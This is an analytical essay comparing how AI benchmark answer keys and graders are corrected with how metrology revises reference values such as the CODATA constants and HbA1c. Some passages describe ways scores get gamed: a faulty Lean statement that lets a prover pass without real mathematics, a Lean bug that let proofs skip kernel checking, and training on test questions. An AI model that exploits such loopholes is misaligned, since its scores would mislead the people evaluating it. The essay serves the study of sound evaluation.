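These programs can also be wrong. Some accept strong numerical evidence in place of a proof, for example by testing whether a proposed method factors certain large numbers quickly enough. Epoch AI tests the programs on easier versions of the problems that have known solutions, but a solution to the full problem may take a form that nobody anticipated. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because the programs that checked them could not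 recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

A program of this kind usually can't confirm that a problem has no solution. Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40 per cent of the problems can't be solved in the required form. As with the unsolved problems in the first FrontierMath, repeated failure doesn't show whether a problem is hard or impossible.

### Proof checkers and the statements they check

Proof checkers can handle a much wider range of mathematics, but someone still has to translate each question into a formal statement. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for bad translations in Lean, a programming language for proofs in which a small program called the kernel checks every step.

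Automatic checks on five sets of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 statements in all, raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a mechanical proof of a fault. The same fault can appear in several variants, so these numbers don't give an error rate. Many warnings concerned Lean's conventions for arithmetic. Lean defines 2/0 as 0, and 2 − 3 as 0 when the numbers are natural numbers, so a formula that looks normal can mean something unexpected.

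Another fault makes a problem trivial. One statement assumed that a sequence had no period shorter than N. The formal version also ruled out a period of zero, which in Lean every sequence has. No sequence could satisfy the assumption, and because anything follows from an impossible assumption, a prover could pass without doing any of the intended mathematics. Other faults make a statement unprovable, so faults can lower scores as well as raise them.

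A well-documented mismatch involves problem 124 in a catalogue of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system built by the company Harmonic, proved a version of it in Lean. In Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Lean users, Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalogue, confirmed that the proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked. But Erdős had asked two versions, and the proof settled only the easier one. The version in the original paper remained open.

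The error apparently came from Erdős's own statement of the problem rather than from its translation, and Lean was not at fault. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the question a consequence of a known result. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the problem. If so, the formal statement matched what Erdős wrote but not what he meant, and no proof checker could have found the difference.

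Sometimes the intended question is unclear. Adamczewski and Bloom describe another Erdős problem, number 741, part of which depends on what "density" means. An AI agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under a second, but it remains open under a third.

Modern checking software prevents most forms of cheating. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success without a proof that the kernel had checked, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it. A newer tool, Comparator, requires a submission to prove exactly the trusted statement and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. It still depends on that statement being right. It also rejects correct arguments that a model can't write out in Lean, so low scores may understate mathematical ability.

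A proof checker can accept many proofs that contribute nothing to the intended result. *ProofVMM* (2026) describes an AI agent that produced 21 supporting theorems, all of which passed the kernel. None of them helped to prove the target, which remained open. The agent had spent part of its time on the wrong problem because it misread what the number 1,152 counted.

People therefore still have to check the statements. For its set of 68 Erdős conjectures, Epoch AI took 50 formal statements from an existing library and had AI write the other 18. Bloom checked whether those 18 matched the original problems. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that its staff were not Lean experts and that errors might remain, and said it was seeking further expert review.

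## How references are revised in metrology and in AI

When someone finds that a reference value is wrong, the people who maintain it have to decide when to change it, who should make the change, and what to do about results that relied on the old value. Metrologists have settled many of these questions in advance. Makers of AI tests have mostly settled them case by case, though some now publish useful records.

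### CODATA's four-year cycle

CODATA's task group issued its first three sets of constants at irregular intervals, in 1973, 1986 and 1998. Since then it has issued a new set every four years, plus a special one in 2017 for the redefinition of the kilogram. NIST's report on the 2022 set describes the process.

The group considered all data available by midnight on 31 December 2022. Results not yet published in a journal were eligible if at least a preprint was available by then. Setting a closing date in advance prevents the group from waiting for a result it wants or stopping early to avoid one it doesn't. The Particle Data Group (PDG), which compiles the properties of particles, also has a written rule for late papers. Its *Schedule 2026* set a cut-off of 6 January 2026 and let the person overseeing each part add papers until 9 February. After that, additions needed the PDG leader's approval,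 which was reserved for special cases.

Several useful results missed the 2022 closing date, including a new mass for the helium nucleus that differed from the recommended value by three standard deviations. NIST's report mentions the discrepancy, but the recommended value stays in force until the next adjustment.

The report lists its inputs and explains why the group left some data out. The 2018 adjustment had used measurements of the proton's radius from experiments that scatter electrons off protons. The group dropped these in 2022 because physicists disagreed about how to analyse the data, and different methods could give significantly different radii. The scattering values would have had little weight anyway, because they were more than ten times less precise than those from muonic hydrogen, in which a muon, a heavier particle, replaces the electron.

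Compilers can make a table look too consistent by dropping data that don't fit, as happened with early values of the speed of light. When the proton radius from ordinary hydrogen was still 2.8 standard deviations above the one from muonic hydrogen, CODATA kept both kinds of data and multiplied their uncertainties by 1.7.

It also had to decide when a new result should replace an old one instead of being averaged with it. NIST's report gives a reason in each case rather than a general formula:

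- A German group remeasured a frequency of hydrogen and got a result that agreed with its earlier one but was 23 times as precise.
- The physicists who had measured the electron's magnetism at Harvard repeated the work at Northwestern University with less than half the uncertainty, and regarded the new result as superseding the old.
- A Paris group that measures the recoil of rubidium atoms discovered faults in its own earlier experiment that it could not correct retroactively. Its new value was about 3 parts in 10⁹ lower.

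All three groups replaced their own results. But when two different laboratories measured the muon's magnetism, CODATA kept both values, even though the second laboratory had borrowed the first one's magnet. This distinction seems sensible, because a team that finds a fault in its own apparatus knows which result is wrong, whereas a disagreement between two teams doesn't show which of them made the mistake.

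The Paris correction was the main reason the fine-structure constant, α, fell by 4.5 times its 2018 uncertainty, and 15 of the other 43 constants in NIST's comparison table changed with it. The table gives each change as a multiple of the old uncertainty, so readers can see where the previous uncertainties were too small. NIST also keeps earlier sets of values online, so someone rechecking a calculation from 2019 can look up the values its author used.

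### Whether the new value of G will count

The next adjustment closes on 31 December 2026, so NIST's measurement of the gravitational constant, G, published on 16 April, is eligible. According to CODATA's *Mission and objectives*, the task group heard about a new G result in September 2025 and planned a session on G for its 2026 meeting. BIPM's *CODATA Task Group on Fundamental Constants (CODATA-TGFC)* lists that meeting for 5 and 6 November.

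CODATA hasn't committed in its published plans to using the new value, but it probably will. In 2022 it kept even the G measurements with the least weight, and adding the NIST result would barely change the mean. If CODATA follows its past practice, it will also keep BIPM's result, since a different laboratory made the new measurement. It expects to release the new set in early 2027.

David Newell, an author of NIST's G measurement, was a member of the task group for the 2022 adjustment and co-wrote its report. If he is still on the group, he will take part in this decision about his own measurement. The group had 16 members from eight countries and BIPM, which limits any one member's influence. The weights also follow from published uncertainties, so an outsider can repeat the calculation. The discussion is less open, because BIPM (2026) keeps the working documents for the November meeting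 behind a login, although the group has posted minutes of earlier meetings.

### Agreeing on criteria before redefining the second

Since 1967, metrologists have defined the second as 9,192,631,770 periods of a particular radiation from caesium atoms. Newer optical clocks use light, which has a much higher frequency. *La seconde va être redéfinie d'ici 2030* (Ruher, 2026) reports that these clocks are up to 100 times as precise as caesium clocks and that metrologists want a new definition by 2030.

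In *Special Session*, Noël Dimarcq, president of the committee responsible for time and frequency, says that metrologists will change the definition of the second only if they agree on one preferred option and meet every mandatory criterion. One option is to choose a single kind of atom, and another is to use a weighted average of several. The criteria include close agreement between optical clocks and continuity with the caesium second, so that the new second is the same length as the old one to within the accuracy of caesium clocks.

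Setting criteria first makes it harder to approve a change merely because the target year has arrived or because an influential laboratory has its preferred clock ready. However, one unmet criterion could postpone a definition that would already be better for many users.

The General Conference on Weights and Measures, which makes the final decision, met in Versailles from 13 to 15 October 2026. According to *Special Session*, the delegates were due to consider a resolution based on an updated version of the plan, which kept 2030 as the target. They did not replace the caesium definition. Luo (2026), in *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒* ("General Conference on Weights and Measures decides to abolish leap seconds"), lists the redefinition among the subjects discussed but reports no vote on it. Luo does report the conference's decision that Coordinated Universal Time, the world's standard time, will stop using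 leap seconds on 20 May 2027.

### HbA1c: a better method with lower numbers

Doctors use a blood test called HbA1c to diagnose diabetes and monitor its treatment. It measures how much of a patient's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, has sugar attached at a particular place. A large American trial in the 1990s linked HbA1c levels to the risk of complications, and doctors based treatment targets on its results. The trial's laboratory method also counted some other molecules as HbA1c, so its HbA1c readings were too high.

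The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC) later developed a more specific reference method. An enzyme cuts a short fragment off the haemoglobin, and the laboratory measures how many of these fragments carry the sugar. The results were about 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower than the old ones. A patient at 7.0 per cent on the old scale, a common treatment target, would have been at 5.3 per cent on the new one. Anyone who mistook that for an old-scale result would have thought the patient didn't have diabetes, since the threshold for diagnosis on the old scale is 6.5 per cent.

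Laboratories therefore kept the old scale and linked it to the new method. They measured the same blood samples both ways and fitted a straight line:

old-scale result (%) = 0.0915 × IFCC result (mmol/mol) + 2.15.

An IFCC result of 53 mmol/mol means that about 53 in every 1,000 haemoglobin molecules carry the sugar. It converts to 7.0 per cent (0.0915 × 53 + 2.15). This conversion kept the evidence from the trial usable, and doctors did not have to work out new thresholds. The different unit also works as a version label, because nobody is likely to confuse 53 with 7.0. British laboratories reported both numbers from 2009 to 2011 before switching to the IFCC unit, while American laboratories still mostly report percentages.

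Test makers can't usually convert AI scores in this way. The HbA1c equation works because the old method overstated nearly everyone's result in a predictable way, but a faulty answer key affects each model differently. In the word-sense test described earlier, SANDWiCH and GPT-5.5 had similar scores on the original key but were 10 points apart on the latest one. No equation that uses only the old score could have predicted both changes, so the models' answers have to be marked again.

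### FrontierMath's record of changes

Epoch AI keeps a public changelog for FrontierMath, its set of difficult mathematics problems. Between 13 November 2025 and 23 January 2026, it moved from version 1.1.0 to 1.1.4. Two of these updates only upgraded software. Another allowed a run to count even if up to 2 per cent of its problems failed to complete.

The 23 January version contained the two Tier 4 fixes mentioned earlier. Epoch AI re-graded the stored answers to the problem whose grader had been faulty, and found that five entries on its leaderboard had the right answer: GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, and GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort. It also ran models again on the problem whose statement had been faulty, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at its "high" setting solved the corrected version.

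Every entry that gained was therefore from OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath. The procedure gives little reason for suspicion, though, because Epoch AI re-ran every model that had scored over 10 per cent on Tier 4. It did not list the re-run models, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 19 per cent, so under this rule it had the same chance to gain as OpenAI's models.

The rule did favour strong models over weak ones. A model that had solved five of the 48 private problems (10.4 per cent) got another chance, while one that had solved four (8.3 per cent) did not. But the rule could have cost a model at most one problem, or 2.1 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of 6 points on Gemini 3 Pro's score.

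An earlier change may have mattered more. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised its token limit tenfold because models were increasingly running out of tokens (the chunks of text they read and write). It re-ran "a selection of recent, high-performing models" and left the other models with their scores from the lower limit. The changelog doesn't give a threshold for selection, so a reader can't tell whether a model was left out because it was too old, too weak or overlooked. A fair comparison would have required re-running every model still available, or marking the old scores as results from a different test.

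The changelog also doesn't record how the two faults in Tier 4 were found, which matters because the way people look for errors affects whose scores go up. Suppose two models are equally good, and a key with 100 answers has ten errors. One model has the right answer to five of the ten, and the other model has the right answer to the other five. If one developer challenges the key only where its own model seems right, its model gains five points and the other gains none, even though every correction is valid.

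On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released the corrected set as version 2. It kept the version 1 page online, with its changelog, and linked to it from the new page, so anyone who finds an old score can see which test it came from.

Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, even for a model whose answers haven't changed. Tier 4 now has 41 private problems instead of 48. If a model solved 12 of the original 48, and all 12 are still in the set and still marked correct, its score would rise from 25 to 29 per cent just because the total is smaller.

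Epoch AI could make scores from before and after the revision partly comparable by also publishing scores on the 203 problems it left unchanged. It would not need to rerun models if it had stored their answers and the test settings had stayed the same. The comparison would be imperfect because faults may be more common among harder problems, so the unchanged problems may be easier than the full set.

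### When a company being tested owns the problems

According to the conflict of interest statement by Besiroglu and colleagues, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 FrontierMath questions. It has the problem statements and solutions for the versions covered by the agreement, except for 50 randomly chosen solutions that were withheld. Epoch AI kept the right to run its own evaluations on all the questions and publish the results.

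The withheld solutions allow a partial check. If OpenAI's models did much better on the questions whose solutions the company has, that would suggest the solutions had influenced training. But with 50 questions in one group and 250 in the other, and accuracy near 50 per cent, the gap due to chance alone would be anywhere up to about 15 points in 95 per cent of cases, so a smaller advantage could easily go unnoticed.

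Ownership also matters when someone disputes an answer. A company that has the official solution can read it, find the weak step and ask for a correction, while a competitor sees only a lower score. Even if OpenAI never misuses its access, it is in a better position to find the errors that hurt its own models.

Payment raises a similar concern, but in one case it did not lead to lenient scoring. Epoch AI disclosed that xAI had paid for the evaluation of its model Grok 4 in July 2025 and provided computing credits. Grok 4 scored 2 per cent on the 48 Tier 4 problems. Network errors affected 8 of them, and Epoch AI's rules for that run generally counted such failures as wrong answers.

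Outsiders can check very little of this, because only 12 of the 338 problems are public. Epoch AI has a good reason to keep the rest private, since models could train on published answers. The statement of one public problem contained an error. Several models had been giving 281718171540, the right answer to the question as written, but were marked wrong because it didn't match the key. Anyone could have worked this out because the problem was public.

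Epoch AI could publish more information without revealing the private problems. The version 2 changelog gives the number of corrections in each tier but not the reasons. Epoch AI could add a short reason for each, such as "ambiguous wording" or "wrong final answer". It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each problem and its solution, combined with a secret random string. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the problem, but an auditor who later received the files could use it to confirm that nobody had changed them.

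### Procedures worth copying, and their costs

Six procedures from these cases seem useful for AI tests, and the simplest is to put a version label on every result. NIST asks American mass laboratories to state that they have applied the kilogram's consensus value from March 2026, because the correction is −12, −10 or −5 µg depending on which earlier value they used.

| Procedure | Existing example | Main cost |
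|---|---|---|
| Version numbers | Dated consensus values for the kilogram | Readers have to check the version before comparing results |
| Dated record of reasons | CODATA's explanation for dropping the scattering data | Staff time, and a risk of revealing private questions |
| "Uncertain" status | HLE-Verified's group of unresolved questions | A smaller test, and a place to hide inconvenient questions |
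| Overlap period | British HbA1c results in both units | Two sets of scores to produce and explain |
| Triggers fixed in advance | CODATA's closing date and the criteria for a new second | Known errors can stay in use for years |
| Separation of reviser and contestant | Partial in CODATA, where contestants sit on a larger group | Fewer qualified reviewers |

The "uncertain" label is for questions on which experts still disagree after a proper review. Test makers could leave these out of the main score but report the range of scores they could produce. Suppose a test has 300 questions, 30 of them uncertain, and a model answers 216 of the other 270 correctly, for a main score of 80 per cent. Its score on all 300 would be 72 per cent if its answers to the uncertain questions were all marked wrong, and 82 per cent if they were all marked right. Showing the range discourages people from using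 the label to remove awkward questions, because each question labelled uncertain widens the range.

An overlap period needs planning because developers withdraw old models. A test maker who waits a year to compare versions may find that half the models are no longer available. Saving every answer from the start is much cheaper. After correcting the key or grader, the test maker can re-mark those answers at almost no cost, as Epoch AI did. Only questions with new wording require new runs, which should cover every available model on the leaderboard. Rerunning the single problem corrected in January 2026 would probably have cost little, since each model needed to answer only one question.

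Rules for when to revise a test should cover both routine revisions and emergencies. A test maker could publish a new version once a year, and revise it sooner if a random sample suggests that more than 5 per cent of the items are faulty. The sample has to include both items that models passed and items they failed. The 5 per cent figure is arbitrary, but it is better to debate it before anyone knows which models' scores will rise.

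The people who revise a reference probably can't be completely separated from those with a stake in it. CODATA doesn't separate them, because the people who understand these experiments best often carry them out. AI developers can find errors in a test by studying their models' thousands of failed attempts, so banning them from reporting errors would leave many uncorrected. A more practical rule would let anyone report an error but leave the decision to people who have no stake in the scores and don't know which model would benefit. Besiroglu and colleagues describe a bounty programme for FrontierMath errors, which could also attract reports from people who don't build models. The test maker would have to pay people to review the reports, and suitable reviewers may be hard to find for research-level mathematics.

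### The case against frequent revision

Leap seconds show that frequent small corrections can cause more trouble than the error they remove. Because the Earth's rotation is slightly irregular, timekeepers have added 27 leap seconds since 1972, one each time the gap between atomic time and the Earth's rotation approached 0.9 seconds. According to Luo, these adjustments disrupted transport, energy and telecommunications systems that depend on continuous time. Recent changes in the Earth's rotation also raised the possibility of the first negative leap second, which would have required systems to skip a second. The conference decided instead to let the gap grow to as much as an hour, which could take centuries.

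The larger gap is tolerable because scientists measure and publish it, so an astronomer who needs the Earth's exact orientation can still apply the correction. The makers of an AI test could likewise publish a list of known minor errors at once and leave the official key alone until the next scheduled version. CODATA does something similar when it reports results that missed the deadline but does not use them.

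Frequent changes to a benchmark's answer key make progress harder to measure. If a model's score rises three points in a quarter when the key changed twice, readers can't tell how much of the rise came from the model. Each revision also gives interested parties another chance to argue for answers that suit them, and some corrections will be wrong.

The electrical committee's rule for the new volt and ohm is a rough guide to when a correction can wait. Owners could delay recalibrating an instrument if its expanded uncertainty was at least 2.5 times the change. Gemini 3 Pro's Tier 4 score had an expanded uncertainty of about 12 points, nearly six times the 2.1 points that one problem was worth, so by this rule either of the January 2026 fixes could have waited for a scheduled release. The version 2 corrections could not have waited, because the errors affected 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and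 could have moved a score by far more than its stated uncertainty.

The argument for waiting to correct an answer key is much weaker when developers use the key for training. They don't need scores to stay comparable from year to year, and each run with a wrong answer can reward the wrong behaviour again. A team that uses the same questions for training and testing could correct the training copy immediately and leave the dated test copy unchanged until the next release.

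## Where the comparison with metrology fails

Several researchers want AI evaluation to borrow much more systematically from metrology. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) set out research priorities for AI safety after a conference with participants from 11 countries. It reported that researchers had only recently begun to study metrology for AI risk, and that current methods generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. It argued that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins.

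*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) proposes a formal theory that would specify when a number can represent a property of an AI system. Lengths meet the basic requirement, because if rod A is longer than rod B, and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. Capability may not meet it, because judges could prefer model A's answers to B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's. No three scores can represent those preferences, but a leaderboard could still give each model a score.

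Temperature scales have physical anchors, such as the freezing point of water. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found little that could serve as an anchor. Only 79 (38 per cent) had definitions or measures based on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. Without an anchor, halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm to its users.

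Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 4.9 per cent of test requests involving hate or toxicity and 19.4 per cent of those involving violence or extremism, about four times as many. Requests involving violence or extremism are also more common, so the formula gives about 7 unsafe replies per 100,000 queries for hate and 150 for violence, a 22-fold difference. (Their table lists 1,150 for violence, which doesn't follow from their inputs.) These figures are easier to interpret than refusal rates, though they still measure unsafe replies rather than injuries.

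### Labels that shape what they measure

If metrologists had chosen a different number for the Planck constant, the kilogram would be a different size, but a brick twice as heavy as another would still be twice as heavy. What counts as "toxic" or "safe", however, depends on the people who define those labels.

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) discusses RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test scored by an automated rater, Perspective API. Researchers came to accept its ratings as a standard despite known biases. Suppose such a rater wrongly penalised any mention of a minority group. Developers who trained their models to score well would teach them to avoid the subject, and measured toxicity would fall because the rater had changed the text it was supposed to measure. Branford and Kraft also note that Perspective API will soon close. If "toxicity" means its score, the scale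 will lose its defining object, much as the kilogram would have if someone had lost the platinum cylinder.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that units are conventions too, and that a convention works well if people state it and apply it consistently. Yu and colleagues recommend that test makers define each harm and say whose values they used, such as those of experts, lawmakers or affected communities. Researchers can then check whether labellers follow the definition and whether the outputs it flags lead to harm. Test makers can't settle the second question by choosing a definition.

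The choice of measurand still matters. Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both fell below the test's "Good" standard 12.5 per cent of the time. Yet the estimated harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, mainly because the researchers assigned ChatGPT 59 per cent of use and Claude 3 per cent. The models therefore look equally safe when the measurand is the failure rate per conversation, but very different when it is total harm across a country. These estimates are rough. A language model graded the responses, and it agreed exactly with an expert on 77 per cent of 30 sampled items. With so small a sample, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 90 per cent.

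The reply therefore works once people have settled on a definition, but they can't use metrology to choose one. Song and colleagues call disagreement over how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", although they note that institutions manage such disagreements by voting. A vote can make a definition legitimate but not accurate, because there is no true value to compare the definition with.

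### Experts who disagree without making a mistake

When two laboratories report values of the gravitational constant G that differ by more than their stated uncertainties allow, at least one has made an error or understated its uncertainty, but two doctors can reach different diagnoses from the same photograph without either doing anything wrong.

Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues studied this in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (2023), using 16,225 dermatology cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, with 1,939 of them in the test set. Each case had up to three photographs, and at least three dermatologists listed the conditions they thought possible, in order of confidence. The AI systems had to choose among 419 conditions.

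Earlier evaluations had reduced these lists to one answer. A condition got 1 point for first place on a list, ½ for second and ⅓ for third, and the condition with the most points became the ground truth. For one photograph, five of six dermatologists listed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and four listed haemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels. If tied conditions share the same place, haemangioma wins by 3.5 points to 3.3. The ground truth would then be haemangioma, with no record that melanoma had scored nearly as high.

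Stutz and colleagues instead used the lists to estimate how probable each condition was. They drew 1,000 sets of probabilities that fitted the lists and scored the AI systems against all of them. For this photograph, one system left melanoma out of its top three choices. Those choices included the most probable condition in 70 per cent of the draws under one statistical model and 52 per cent under another. A system that listed both conditions included the most probable one in at least 99 per cent of the draws under either model.

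For at least a quarter of the test cases, the leading diagnosis was substantially uncertain. Accuracy over the whole set varied by up to 4 per cent between the best and worst draws, and the usual single-answer method typically overestimated accuracy. The size of these effects depends on how much the analysts trust each dermatologist. Nobody knows the right level of trust, so Stutz and colleagues reported results for several.

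More opinions would solve only part of the problem. With enough dermatologists, the estimated probabilities would stabilise, as an average does when random errors cancel. But they might stabilise at 50 per cent melanoma and 50 per cent haemangioma, because the photograph doesn't contain enough information to decide. Two dermatologists reviewed some of the most uncertain cases and attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a few cases to mistakes. Their review was informal, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

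Such cases also make it hard to tell good systems from bad ones. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three radiologists' labels for 500 chest X-rays with the majority verdict of five others. The three matched that verdict about 95 per cent of the time when the five were unanimous, but only 63 per cent of the time when the five had split three to two, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

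The effect was large in spotting medical devices such as tubes. On unanimous cases, the radiologists scored 0.98 on the F1 measure and beat two leading AI models by more than 22 points. On split cases, their score fell to 0.72, while the models stayed at about 0.76 and so appeared slightly better. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. They also remark that when two doctors disagree about a disease, a coin flip can't be wrong, since it must match one of them. But the coin flip can still be wrong about whether the patient has the disease.

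The best reply is that the disagreement often comes from a badly specified measurand. Bokulich and Parker's *Understanding Data Uncertainty* notes that metrologists already list an incomplete definition among their sources of uncertainty. Asking which disease a patient has calls for one answer, which the photograph may not reveal, whereas asking which diagnoses the photograph supports may allow several. The paper also shows how an uncertainty statement can handle categories as well as quantities. For example, a record of an insect's species might add that it could belong to either of two others. *The problem with the ‘truth’* makes a similar proposal for endometriosis, where scans, surgery and tissue samples often give conflicting results. If three radiologists interpret a scan differently, the label would record the spread of their opinions.

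But a higher reference can't always settle the question. Doctors often examine tissue under a microscope to resolve a doubtful diagnosis, but *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens* reports that six specialists were unanimous on only 43 of 73 skin samples. They split three to three on five samples, and on four others most of the specialists contradicted the original label.

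Some labels, however, are simply wrong. In *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to find suspicious images in six dermatology test sets, and dermatologists confirmed that some were mislabelled. Separating such errors from honest disagreement takes expert judgement. Latent-class methods can't do it alone because they assume that every case has one true category.

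### Systems that adapt to the test

Developers push AI systems towards higher scores, sometimes by training them on the test itself. Handling a metal weight also changes it slightly through wear, but not systematically towards the reading its owner wants.

A model that has memorised the answers to a quarter of a test and can solve 60 per cent of the rest scores 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60, or 70 per cent. Running the test again gives about the same result, so the extra 10 points behave like a systematic error. The inflated score can help a company sell the model, whereas most systematic errors in physics serve no one's commercial interest.

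Branford and Kraft give two examples of why outsiders worry. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the company's results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" by using different models for different tests. OpenAI and Epoch AI did not disclose OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath until OpenAI announced its o3 model, and they had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Branford and Kraft say that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". That goes too far in the second case, because a verbal agreement is a weak safeguard but its weakness isn't evidence that OpenAI broke it.

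Test makers can respond with new or secret questions. They could keep a reserve of equally difficult questions, much as BIPM keeps some of its platinum–iridium standards out of routine use. If the model above scored 70 per cent on the routine questions and 60 per cent on the reserve, the gap would reveal the memorised answers. But testing a model on a company's own servers gives the company access to the questions, so even reserve questions stop being secret once they are used. Song and colleagues want "double-blind" testing, in which evaluators can't see the model's internal parameters and developers can't see which tests the evaluators run. They think this is feasible but say much of the engineering remains to be done.

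Keeping test questions secret doesn't help when developers train on similar ones. A model trained on repairs to the 12 software projects in SWE-bench may get better at those projects without improving much elsewhere. Testers could detect this with questions from other projects, but not with reserve questions from the same 12. Exam boards face much the same problem with students who study past papers. Perrier's proposed theory draws on both physics and psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities, and psychometrics is probably the better guide here.

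### One maker instead of many laboratories

In 1875, seventeen states signed the Metre Convention, which created the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). National institutes now compare their standards regularly, and the 2024 kilogram comparison involved ten laboratories and two unrelated methods. An AI test set usually has one maker and often has no second version to compare it with.

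AI's lack of comparable institutions is a historical difference rather than a fundamental one, since metrologists had to build theirs too. Song and colleagues point out that rival aircraft makers such as Boeing and Airbus share safety information, and suggest that AI companies and governments could cooperate on risk thresholds and some evaluations. But agreement was easier to reach in metrology because traders on both sides of a border gain from a common kilogram, whereas an AI company may prefer the test on which its own model does best.

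Test makers could imitate independent realizations without a treaty. Two teams could each write 300 questions from the same specification, without seeing each other's work. Suppose a model scores 78 per cent on one set and 70 on the other. The combined standard uncertainty from the choice of questions is about 3.6 points, so the gap is hard to attribute to chance. If every model scores about 8 points lower on the second set, that set is probably harder. If the models rank in a different order on the two sets, the sets are measuring different things.

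However, both teams may have done their work correctly. Two different tests can both meet a specification such as "graduate-level chemistry", whereas defining the kilogram by the Planck constant allows it only one mass. Comparing the two tests would show how vague the specification is, which a single test can't do.

### Chang on correcting a standard with its own instruments

The anchors that Yu and colleagues admire were not always reliable. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how eighteenth-century experimenters found that the temperature of boiling water varied with the vessel and with how vigorously the water boiled. They discovered this using thermometers that themselves depended on fixed points. A Royal Society committee led by Henry Cavendish recommended using the steam above the water instead because its temperature was steadier.

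Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People start with a standard they have some reason to trust, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. For temperature, the first standard was touch, and people trusted early thermometers because the readings mostly agreed with it. But if someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermometer gives a single reading for that water, and people came to trust it over their hands.

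In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault couldn't look up the true temperature to find out which type of thermometer was best, so he tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, as they must if the type is accurate. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well even when he varied the density of the air. He could therefore reject mercury for precise work without knowing the true temperature.

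On Chang's account, AI-assisted correction of an answer key isn't necessarily circular. A model that learned partly from human answers can find a mistake in one of them, as a thermometer can correct the sense of touch that first made it credible. But the correction has to improve something besides the model's score. Regnault's method suggests a test in which several teams correct the same key separately, each with help from a different company's model. If each version favours the model that helped produce it, nobody should trust any of them. Agreement between the versions is necessary but not sufficient for trusting them, because the models may share mistakes.

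### Tal on accuracy without access to true values

Eran Tal, a philosopher who has studied atomic clocks, offers a stricter test. In his view, physicists are entitled to call their clocks accurate if different kinds of clock agree within their uncertainties and if those uncertainties come from sound models of how each clock works. Physicists need these models because the definition of the second refers to undisturbed caesium atoms at absolute zero, a condition no real clock can meet. They use a mathematical model of each clock to calculate how far heat, gravity and magnetic fields shift its frequency, correct for each effect, and estimate the remaining uncertainty.

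Both conditions are needed, because anyone can make conflicting results agree by enlarging their uncertainties. CODATA did this for G with its expansion factor, but nobody had a model of what had gone wrong, so by Tal's standard the resulting agreement only weakly supports the value.

Matching answers from three AI models are not enough to justify a correction to an answer key. The reviewers should be able to explain why the old answer was wrong, such as a step that dropped a minus sign, and how each method of checking the new answer could fail. As with the Kibble balance and the silicon sphere, agreement between two different methods, such as a written proof and a numerical calculation, is stronger evidence than agreement between two similar models.

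Toxicity ratings can't yet meet Tal's standard, because nobody has a good model of how a rating relates to harm. Researchers can show that the ratings are repeatable, but not yet that they are accurate.

Chang's account seems to best describe how AI answer keys improve, while Tal's is more useful for deciding whether a particular correction is an improvement. Neither account requires direct access to the truth. Bokulich and Parker add that an uncertainty estimate can be wrong, can improve over time, and should be judged by whether it is good enough for its purpose. A rough error estimate may be adequate for ranking two very different models but not for certifying a medical system.

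### What the phrase "ground truth" can hide

Besides objecting to inaccurate labels, Branford and Kraft argue that once a benchmark becomes a standard, people forget that someone chose its labels and treat them as natural facts. Those choices then affect which systems companies build and which ones regulators allow. The European Union's AI Act, for example, calls for benchmarking the accuracy of high-risk systems. Branford and Kraft say that wealthy companies and elite Western institutions hold most of the power to make these choices, while the users whom the tests misrepresent have little say.

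Some questions have definite answers that don't depend on who has power. One physics question in Humanity's Last Exam had a negative reference answer for a ratio that can't be negative, and no institution could have made that answer right. If we treated every label as a choice of values, we would have no grounds for calling that answer a mistake.

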